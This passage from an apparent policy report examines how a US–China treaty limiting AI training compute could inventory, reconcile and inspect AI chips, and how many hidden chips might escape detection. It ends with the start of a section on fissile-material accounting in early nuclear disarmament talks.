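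Which chips to count depends on the purpose of the limit. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad matter for what those companies can train today, but matter less for a Chinese breakout, because Malaysia could cut the power to a data centre in Johor and an American owner could end the rental. That safeguard doesn't apply to chips inside China, even if a foreign company owns them.

### Secret and small holdings

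The American total is also uncertain, even though the largest owners are public companies. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, run separate cloud services for classified government work. A company's total may include the chips in those services without showing who uses them. Other government purchases may fall into the "Other" row of Epoch AI's ownership data.

World sales estimates still include most of these chips, since Nvidia receives revenue whether or not the buyer's work is secret, but it is hard to identify who owns the chips and where they are. China's military and intelligence agencies could also hold secret stocks, and chips that a Chinese company makes for them may never appear in public sales figures. Neither country could determine national totals from commercial records alone.

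Chips held by small owners are also hard to count. Universities, hospitals and start-ups may buy a few servers through resellers and have little reason to report them. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS found were bundled into larger contracts, so even a complete list of contracts might not show how many chips each buyer received. A few missing servers hardly affect a national total, but an American or Chinese declaration would have to combine records from many organisations that have never kept an inventory for this purpose.

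### Why each side may distrust the other's records

Nvidia's accounts are good evidence of total sales, because false figures could lead to lawsuits and criminal charges, but they are weaker evidence of where the chips are. Chinese negotiators could accept the sales total and still doubt an American list of owners, especially if it left out classified sites. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese customers, and none would say.

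American negotiators would have similar doubts about Chinese companies' records. A company that admitted to smuggling chips could expose its suppliers to prosecution and itself to sanctions. Huawei would also have reason to hide how many dies it obtained from TSMC. Some smaller Chinese chip designers plan to go public, and their filings could make part of the Chinese total easier to check.

Official totals can also be ambiguous. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second). If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. The total falls to about 800,000 if the figure counts 8-bit operations.

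Public statements about Chinese chips may also serve commercial or political aims. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that China was "right behind us" while Nvidia was seeking permission to sell more chips there. A low estimate of Huawei's output, like the Commerce Department's, supports the view that export controls work. Either claim could be sincere, but negotiators from both countries would have reason to check it.

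The design of a treaty could change whether companies and governments prefer chip totals that are too high or too low. A flat cap on holdings would reward a country for declaring too few chips, while quotas based on existing holdings would reward it for declaring too many.

Intelligence agencies may have better estimates than outside researchers. They can intercept messages and recruit informants, and companies that didn't expect a treaty may have left ordinary purchase records. But a government that used this evidence to challenge another country's declared total could reveal its sources. If it withheld them, the other country could dismiss its estimate.

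## How a declared chip inventory would be built and checked

Because the United States and China have reasons to doubt each other's records, each entry in an inventory would need a check from another source. Scher and colleagues describe how this could work in Article V and Appendix D of their draft treaty. They call their numbers best guesses, and nobody has tried the procedure with AI chips. It has five steps:

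1. Owners report their chips to their own government.
2. The government sends a register to the treaty's technical body.
3. Officials compare the register with sales records.
4. Inspectors visit the declared sites, count the chips and identify them.
5. Parties log every later transfer and every destroyed chip.

### Declaring the chips

Owners would have to report any cluster with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. An owner with three standard servers of eight H100s each in the same building would have to report them, even if the servers weren't connected.

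Each government would then have 120 days to submit its register and would have to update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, model, quantity and any serial numbers. It would also record the links between chips, which a total in H100-equivalents leaves out.

This step should get most ordinary owners to report their chips, especially if they benefit financially. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy the chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who move theirs to a monitored site. This step would still miss owners who have never heard of the rule, those who bought smuggled chips, and anything a government chose to leave out.

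Sets of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer would stay off the register. An owner could split 10,000 H100s into 667 sets of at most 15 and report none of them. Article V forbids such splitting, but the register wouldn't reveal it. Inspectors would need older records showing that the chips had once been together.

### The timetable

Appendix D sets earlier deadlines for larger clusters. The table compares these deadlines with the time a cluster would need to reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

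| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the ceiling | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

Authorities would register each cluster at about the time it could finish a forbidden training run, except for the very largest clusters. The first day's target depends on work done before the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues expect governments to be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents by then, and to send staff to the major data centres on day 1 so that nobody can remove chips.

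Article V of the draft treaty gives parties 120 days to register every covered cluster and move it to a declared site, but Appendix D allows two years for the smallest clusters. The deadlines are compatible if owners must report within 120 days and authorities have the rest of the two years to find those who didn't, but the treaty would have to specify this.

Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register most chips quickly because a few large sites hold most of the capacity. Their projection assumes that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very large clusters and many small ones. They fitted this distribution to data on known AI supercomputers, but small clusters attract less publicity, so the data are a weak guide to their number. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres covers only 15% of the world's capacity, and governments would have to locate much of the rest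 through owners or intelligence agencies.

Moving chips could take longer than listing them. Large data centres could keep their chips and add monitoring, but owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to send theirs to a larger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some of these larger sites might need new buildings first. Installation alone took CoreWeave about three months in early 2025, so 120 days leaves little time for construction.

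### Matching declarations with sales records

Officials would next collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They would subtract the declared and destroyed chips from the number sold. The figures below are invented and assume that the sales total excludes chips that owners legally resold abroad.

| Chip model | Sold in the country | Declared | Certified destroyed | Unexplained |
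|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (about three years old) | 400,000 | 340,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| B (new) | 600,000 | 585,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| C (new) | 200,000 | 210,000 | 0 | −10,000 |
| Total | 1,200,000 | 1,135,000 | 13,000 | 52,000 |

The total of 52,000 understates the problem because a surplus of model C offsets part of the shortage in A and B. Owners declared 10,000 more of model C than the sales records contain, perhaps because someone smuggled in the extra chips. Officials should therefore compare the figures for each model separately, and check serial numbers where they can.

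The 50,000 missing model A chips could be hidden, or owners could have thrown them away before the treaty existed. If 4% had failed each year, about 46,000 of the original 400,000 would have broken by now, which could explain nearly the whole gap. At 1% a year, only about 12,000 would have broken, and at least 38,000 would need another explanation. An inspector who didn't know the failure rate couldn't tell from the totals alone whether the missing chips had been hidden or thrown away.

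Sales records also show where a chip was first sold, which may not be where it is now. If Megaspeed's missing GPUs had gone to China, a reconciliation would show a shortage in the countries where the company operated and nothing unusual in China. Officials would have to compare registers across countries to match one party's surplus with another's shortage.

Scher and colleagues consider sales records very useful to domestic authorities for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or fewer. They rate the same records very useful for international checks at every cluster size. That international rating seems too generous, because they also suggest that foreign inspectors might see only samples of the records. A government that controlled a chip factory could also falsify both the sales ledger and the declaration so that they matched. Inspectors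 would then need outside evidence, such as the factory's purchases of memory from foreign suppliers.

### Counting and identifying chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit declared data centres and check a random sample of the registered chips. If chips could leave between visits, the sites would also need cameras and controlled exits.

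The sample size depends on the smallest discrepancy inspectors need to detect. Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips and 100 of them are missing. Inspectors who looked for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 10 were missing, the same sample would have a 26% chance, and inspectors would have to check about 2,600 chips to get back to 95%.

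Sampling catches chips that are on the list but not in the building, which matters if a party inflates its declaration to win a larger replacement quota or removes chips after registering them. No sample, however large, can catch chips that were never on the list.

Inspectors would also have to check that each chip was the one on the register. A party could copy serial numbers onto other boards, or move the same chips between sites ahead of the inspectors. Officials could reduce the risk of moved chips by stopping all transfers during the count or by visiting several sites on the same day. To catch copied serial numbers, they could check each chip's identity electronically. Some chips, including the H100, hold a private key, a secret number that lets them sign messages in a way that other devices can't copy. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the key in existing chips would withstand an attack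 by a capable government with physical access to the chip.

### Transfers, repairs and destruction

An accurate inventory would go out of date as soon as owners moved chips. Under Article V, a party would have to give at least 14 days' notice of a transfer, get approval from the technical body and let inspectors watch. In an emergency, it could move the chips first and report afterwards. A record of who held the chips at each stage would help inspectors find where any went missing.

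Read literally, the rule covers even a single faulty chip on its way to a repair shop. If a data centre with 100,000 chips lost 4% of them a year, about 11 would fail each day. Drafters would probably need a simpler procedure for routine repairs, in which the data centre would keep faulty chips in sealed storage until an inspector could deal with them in batches.

Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. Otherwise, a party could report 1,000 working chips as broken, remove them from the inventory and move them to a hidden site. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments pay owners a reduced price for chips that really are broken, so that nobody repairs them for use in an unmonitored facility.

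The draft leaves the method of destruction to a later annex. Inspectors would have to identify each chip before its owner destroyed it, since a party could otherwise destroy cheap boards and keep the valuable ones. Chips that owners discarded before the treaty would have no certificates of destruction, and the parties would have to agree on how many to write off.

### Why old chips are harder to bring in

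Governments could register new chips at the factory. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate advanced AI chips, and inspectors at these plants could give each chip an identifier and check its security features before shipment. The millions of older chips left the factory without treaty identifiers or a secure way to report their location, and many have since passed through resellers. Governments could bring these older chips under control in four main ways.

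| Method | Published time estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Move chips to monitored sites | 120 days in Article V, up to 2 years in Appendix D | Authorities must find the chips first |
| Update their firmware | Requirement from day 1, with no date for full coverage | Owners can decline the update |
| Attach security devices | 1–3 years | Authorities must find the chips first, and the devices need development |
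| Wait for secure new chips to replace them | 2–5 years | Old chips may keep working for much longer |

An update to a chip's firmware, the basic software built into it, could make the chip report its location without a visit from an inspector. Scher and colleagues would bundle location tracking with security fixes that owners want, which might persuade a business or a university to install the update. They don't expect this to work against a government, which could do without the fixes or break the chip's security.

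A retrofitted device would be harder to avoid. One design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), places a small secure processor beside the AI chip and seals both in an enclosure. The processor reports the chip's location and can restrict what it does, and the device could destroy the chip if someone opened the enclosure. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version that reports location would take one to two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and install. Each side would also have to be confident that the other hadn't built a secret weakness into the device.

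Scher and colleagues are less optimistic in their later draft treaty. They cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that strong on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop, and they saw little progress in the year after it appeared. They allow another one to two years to retrofit old chips, provided governments already know where the chips are. Development and retrofitting together would therefore take three to seven years, compared with one to three in the earlier report. The estimates cover somewhat different technologies, but the gap is a reason not to base a treaty deadline on either.

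Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, focus mainly on what chips are doing. They consider network taps and sensors that owners could add to existing chips. The taps would record the data passing between chips, and the sensors would measure things such as power use, so inspectors could compare a chip's activity with its owner's account. The strongest taps would need redesigned hardware around the chip, and chips that rely on insecure built-in features might have to be replaced. Much of this technology doesn't exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around it until researchers make substantial progress.

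The plans also differ in how many old chips they need to cover. Baker and colleagues want to oversee work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, so they can ignore small clusters. Scher and Thiergart warn that a party could link many smaller sites for one large training run, and think inspectors may need to monitor fairly small data centres. The draft treaty goes furthest, with a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. A higher threshold would make the inventory much easier to finish but would leave more chips out of it.

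Replacement is the slowest method under a production cap. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to five years includes the time for secure chips to become most of the stock, which depends on factories making many of them. In the earlier example with a cap of 3.3 million H100-equivalents a year, old chips would still make up more than half the stock after four years. A government that wanted both a tight cap and secure chips would have to move or retrofit most of the old ones.

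### Location checks in 2026

Chips can already report roughly where they are. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would show that the chip was not in China. A slow reply is less informative because distance or network congestion could cause it. The test also depends on the chip's private key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could have another device near the server answer in the chip's place.

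Engineers have demonstrated this method on H100s, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). Nvidia now has its own product, Fleet Intelligence, which estimates location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). The software was optional for customers when Nvidia first described it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

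According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. Those GPUs are about 1% of the AI chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will apply or what happens to customers who ignore it.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software runs on the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity and settings only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older Hopper chips such as the H100 therefore again get weaker protection. The data also go to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and Chinese negotiators would have little reason to accept an American company's servers as a neutral source. According to Converge Digest,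 Nvidia has published the code of the program that collects the data, so customers can at least see what it sends.

The US Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track or audit advanced chips sent abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this account.

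*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to put the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act was not yet law. The version a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" instead of electronic tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that operators could move chips before an expected inspection. The department could respond by making the audits unannounced.

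Even with strict audits, the act would produce only part of an inventory. It applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would leave out chips that stay in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. It also seems to leave out chips already installed in other countries unless they move again. The act would still give officials practice with location records and audits, both of which a treaty body would need on a much larger scale.

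### Objections to a full register

The most obvious objection is cost, since buying 200,000 H100-equivalents, 1% of the world total at the end of 2025, would take about $6 billion at the draft's prices. Inspections could be harder than purchases. If 5% of the world total were in clusters of 50 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have 20,000 sites to visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, monitors a little over 700 declared facilities. Article V would therefore let the technical body tell parties to consolidate their chips into fewer places.

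Companies would also object to revealing their plans. A rival could learn from the register how much computing power an AI developer had and how it connected its chips, while sales records would disclose customers and prices. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. Showing inspectors only samples of the sales records would expose less but make a false entry easier to hide. On-chip checks could also help because, as Scher and Thiergart note, they might reveal only a chip's general location.

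A list of every large cluster would also help an attacker. Scher and colleagues see some benefit in this, because a government is less likely to attempt a breakout if others can quickly disable its chips. But a state could also use the list in a war unrelated to AI. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a comparable risk in the 1991 START I treaty, when they exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement.

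Satellites can already find the largest data centres, so a register would mainly reveal smaller and classified sites. Some of these belong to military and intelligence agencies, which would be the most reluctant to declare them. A government that feared an attack on its declared chips would also have a reason to leave some off the register, even if it had no plan to break the limit on training.

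## How many undeclared chips could stay hidden, and how much they would matter

Inspectors would have to find an undeclared site by its appearance, electricity use, staff or purchase records. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that if nobody is trying to hide the sites, inspectors could find most of those with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts (MW) of power. If a party is trying to hide them, they estimate that inspectors can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

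### Why smaller sites are harder to find

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so cooling equipment is the best outside clue to what a building contains. Epoch AI also looks for backup generators and electrical substations when it studies data centres in satellite images. The table shows how these clues change with a data centre's size, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Where else similar cooling is found |
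|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a building this small stands out. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container and has nothing unusual on the outside.

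Electricity use also makes large data centres easier to find than small ones. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW. This is probably an undercount, but inspectors could visit that many places. To find a hidden 0.1 MW site, they would have to pick it out from millions of ordinary business customers in the United States alone.

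Smaller sites also employ fewer people and attract less publicity. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases. It adds that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power. The 100 MW figure is ten times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become much harder, but Epoch AI relies on public information and isn't trying to search whole countries.

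Some methods also need the suspected country's cooperation. Satellites can photograph a site without permission, but aircraft need access to the airspace and power records have to come from the utility. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling equipment must be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

### How firm the 10,000 figure is

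The figure of 10,000 is based on a single open study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. In that study, Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the test and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four used 3.2 MW, so the test can't show whether the program starts to fail at 10 MW or closer to 4 MW.

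Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a large country. If inspectors scanned a million buildings and the program wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would have 10,000 false leads to check. However, intelligence agencies may have better methods than a public study. Scher and colleagues think these agencies could probably find sites as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they don't test this judgement.

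The range for deliberately hidden sites is even less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to hide, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW. But a party could suppress or disguise some of a site's physical signals, and there is little public research on how well this would work. Chips in storage don't produce these signals, so inspectors would have to rely on records and informants to find them.

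Newer chips will make the problem harder because they do more work with the same power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data centre in Nebraska with about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computing equipment, or 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI projects that it will have 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, or nearly 2,300 per megawatt. At that efficiency, inspectors who could find every site above 10 MW could still miss a cluster of about 23,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 8,400 at the data centre's current efficiency.

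### The million chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate the most that anyone could be hiding:

1. They start with 20.2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate of world sales.
2. They subtract the 15.7 million that Epoch AI traced to named companies, which leaves 4.5 million.
3. Of these, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies and 3.36 million to other owners.
4. They expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

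The last step is a judgement, and the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But at Scher and Thiergart's rate of power use per chip, a million H100s in one place would need about 1,300 MW, more than five times as much as the Omaha site, and satellites would easily find a cluster that large. The figure makes more sense as a limit on all hidden sites combined.

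Most of the 3.36 million are probably not hidden. The "Other" category includes Tesla, for example, because Epoch AI wanted to keep its charts simple, though it is confident about how many chips Tesla owns. Epoch AI also describes CoreWeave as one of these other owners. CoreWeave has 850 MW of active data centres, enough to power about 650,000 chips if they were all H100s, or nearly a fifth of the category. A government with access to sales records and tax returns could probably identify many more of these owners.

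Companies could also hide chips they are known to own. Epoch AI traced the 15.7 million H100-equivalents to companies, but didn't trace most of them to particular buildings. If those companies left 1% out of their declarations, perhaps on a government's orders, 157,000 H100-equivalents would be missing. Smuggled chips could also account for much of the million, since Epoch AI's central estimate for them is 660,000 and the top of its range is 1.6 million. A million is therefore a reasonable planning figure, but treaty drafters shouldn't rely on it as a maximum.

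The number of unaccounted-for chips will also grow with the total stock. If the stock reaches 50 million and 5% is still unaccounted for, that number will be 2.5 million.

### Why a deeper cut makes the same error worse

A count that missed only 5% of the world's chips would be far more accurate than today's public estimates. Whether 5% is good enough depends on how far the agreement reduces the stock. If inspectors miss a share *m* of the chips and the parties cut the counted ones by a share *c*, the stock that remains is:

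**remaining share = m + (1 − m) × (1 − c)**

Suppose the parties want to destroy 90% of all chips, but their count misses 5%. They keep a tenth of the 95% they counted, which is 9.5% of the original stock. The missed 5% also survives, so 14.5% remains instead of 10%. If the agreement instead let them keep a fixed number of declared chips equal to 10% of the true total, 15% would remain.

| Planned cut | Planned remainder | Actual remainder if 5% is missed | Excess over the plan | Hidden share of what remains |
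|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 81% | 1% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 45% | 34% |
| 99% | 1% | 5.95% | 495% | 84% |

Failing to count some hidden chips hardly changes the result of a 20% cut, but after a 99% cut, the party that hid them could own most of the computing power left in the world.

The error could also fall mainly on one country. Suppose China declared the 1.1 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's ownership data but left out 660,000 smuggled ones. The missing chips would be only about 3% of the world total. After a 90% cut, though, China would have 770,000, more than four times the 176,000 it should have. If the United States declared 14 million and made the same cut, it would have 1.4 million left. Its stock would have gone from about eight times the size of China's to less than twice.

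This example assumes that the Chinese government could control every smuggled chip, which is unlikely. The United States could also gain from hiding chips. Its stock is so much larger that leaving 5% undeclared would hide 700,000 chips, more than the central estimate for all smuggled chips in China.

### What hidden chips could compute

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach the proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days if it ran at half its peak 8-bit speed, as Scher and colleagues assume. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak, it would take 2.9 days. In a year it could perform between 1 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on the assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

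On the same 16-bit assumptions, the 660,000 H100-equivalents in the central smuggling estimate could perform about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) gives the H100's exact 16-bit rating as 989 trillion operations per second, which would lower the result by about 1%. The total would be enough for 16 training runs the size of Grok 4's each year, but only if one party could run all the chips together.

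Power is the first difficulty. If the chips were all H100s, they would need about 860 MW. A party could hardly hide that much power use in one place, so it would have to spread the chips out. With 10,000 chips at each site, it would need 66 sites, each with its own building, power supply and staff.

The chips would then have to exchange results over slow links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over ordinary home connections would take 5,000 years with the simplest method. Better methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before combining its changes with the other sites' changes. In one set of experiments, sites could exchange results 500 times less often with only a small loss in performance.

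The loss grows with the number of sites. Using eight sites instead of one has the same effect as cutting the computing power by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extends this trend to 10,000 sites and estimates a sixfold penalty. On the same trend, the penalty for 66 sites would be about 2.3-fold, so the 660,000 H100-equivalents could do the equivalent of about seven Grok 4 runs a year instead of 16. With 6,600 sites of 100 H100-equivalents each, the party could do about three. These figures are rough because the trend comes from small numbers of sites and may not hold for thousands.

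Better connections would reduce the delays. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a company could spread a single training run over 23 large sites by building a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. But a government would struggle to keep such a major construction project secret.

Scattered ownership probably reduces the total the most. Smuggled chips belong to many companies, which bought them for their own work. To use all of them in one training run, a government would have to seize or borrow them, interrupt that work and make different chip models work together. Many more people would learn about the project. If the government gathered only a tenth of the chips, it would have 66,000 H100-equivalents with a yearly output of about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still more than Grok 4's training run used. Those chips would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in about 11 hours.

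These difficulties matter much less if the legal limit is low. The largest training runs over the internet so far have used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is about a thousandth of the largest centralised runs, but the upper figure is more than half of the proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs of this kind have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers for medical research, was fast enough at its peak to perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Slow links therefore wouldn't keep a party below the limit, even if they kept it from matching the largest AI companies.

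### Whether hidden sites would be discovered

Scher and colleagues are fairly optimistic about finding the large sites. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and its transmission lines are visible even in public satellite images. They suggest that inspectors visit every place with unusually high power use, including those with an innocent explanation, such as aluminium smelters. They also think large secret government facilities probably don't exist yet. If that is right, inspectors would have much less to find under an early agreement than under one made after governments had started building them.

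Scher and colleagues also expect help from informants. A large site needs researchers, operators, cooling technicians and suppliers, and any of them could report it. They argue that governments would sign such a treaty only if fear of advanced AI were already widespread, so some of these people would probably share that fear. This is plausible, but the same people might also believe that a rival country was cheating, and see their own project as a necessary defence.

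Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence among six largely independent ways to check compliance. Whistleblower programmes are relatively simple and need no new technology, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The usefulness of interviews depends on whether those people can lie convincingly. A site with a few dozen carefully chosen staff could therefore be much less likely to be exposed by an informant than one with thousands.

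Spreading chips over more sites makes each site harder to find but gives inspectors more chances to find one. If inspectors had a 5% chance of finding any given site in a year, and the chances were independent, they would have a 97% chance of finding at least one of 66 sites. But that discovery might reveal only 10,000 of the 660,000 hidden H100-equivalents. It would matter mainly because it would prove that the party had cheated and provide documents and witnesses that could lead to other sites.

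Timing also favours a cheater, because a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could break the 10²⁴ limit within three days, long before an inspector was likely to arrive. A project that needs thousands of chips for months, which is the kind Baker and colleagues have in mind, is easier to catch. The case for optimism about detection is convincing for sites near 100,000 H100-equivalents that run for a long time. It is much weaker for sites below 10,000, and little evidence supports it below 1,000.

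### How much error a limit can tolerate

How many hidden chips it would take to break a limit depends on how high the limit is. The table shows the smallest cluster that could break each limit within a year, using Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed.

| Limit on a training run | H100-equivalents needed | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | 0.00016% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 320 | 0.0016% |
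| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,200 | 0.016% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 32,000 | 0.16% |

Even for the highest limit, a count would have to be accurate to within 0.16% of the world stock to rule out a violation. A count with a 5% error could miss a million H100-equivalents, enough for about 30 clusters that each break that limit. Counting chips would therefore not be enough to enforce any of these limits. Negotiators would also need to be confident that inspectors could find any cluster large enough to break the limit.

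That seems possible at 10²⁷ FLOP, the ceiling in the proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. Inspectors could usually find a cluster of 32,000 chips if nobody were hiding it, but a determined party might still conceal it. At 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, the cluster would be far too small to find from outside.

Higher limits also make it easier to check the chips that inspectors know about. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, imagines that inspectors examine a random sample of chips for traces of forbidden training. They would need to examine about 3,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a country with 100,000 chips, but only about 770 for a run nearly four times as large.

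An agreement meant to preserve a balance between countries could tolerate much larger errors, as long as the cuts were small.

A model trained in breach of a legal limit also may not be dangerous. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP below the level they expected to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025, so a secret run just above the ceiling might produce a model no better than those anyone could download. If danger began at 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would need to worry about hidden clusters of 3,200 H100-equivalents or more, and could miss many smaller ones without disaster.

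Nobody knows where that danger level is, and better algorithms would lower it. Suppose it is 10²⁷ FLOP today and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is a disputed estimate. The cluster needed would then shrink from 32,000 H100-equivalents to about 3,600 in two years, well below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to find most sites.

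## Unaccounted fissile material in the disarmament talks of 1946 to 1964

Nuclear negotiators in the 1950s also faced the problem that a small counting error matters more as cuts get deeper. Their stated goal was to abolish nuclear weapons. But by then the United States and the Soviet Union had been making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for years without outside monitoring. Without proof of how much it had made, neither country could have shown that it had given everything up.

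### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mining. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

At that time, a nearly complete count of fissile material was still possible. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had very few. Its plants had been running for less than three years, and the Soviet Union hadn't yet built a reactor that could make plutonium in large amounts. Controls on mines and plants would have covered almost all the fissile material made later.

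The plan failed anyway. The Soviet government wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic bombs before setting up controls, and it refused to give up its veto over penalties for violations. A US government history in ICAAD's online collection of nuclear documents reflects the American view, blaming the stalemate largely on repeated Soviet rejections of the plan. For Moscow, the plan meant admitting inspectors and giving up work on a Soviet bomb while the United States kept its own bombs for the time being. The two sides were therefore already divided over inspection and unequal strength when there was still little fissile material to account for.

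The stock then grew quickly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and Britain followed in 1952. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010), a collection of declassified US documents, cites an estimate that American plants made enough fissile material for about 140 weapons a year in 1950–51 and for more than 7,000 a year by 1960.

### Why nobody could reconstruct past production

To check that a country had handed over all its fissile material, inspectors would have had to work out how much it had ever made and subtract how much it had used up, and both figures were uncertain.

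A reactor makes roughly a gram of plutonium for every megawatt of heat it produces for a day. The total therefore depends on the reactor's power, how many days it ran, and how long each batch of fuel stayed inside. Inspectors who arrived ten years later would have had to rely on operating logs, which the owner could have rewritten.

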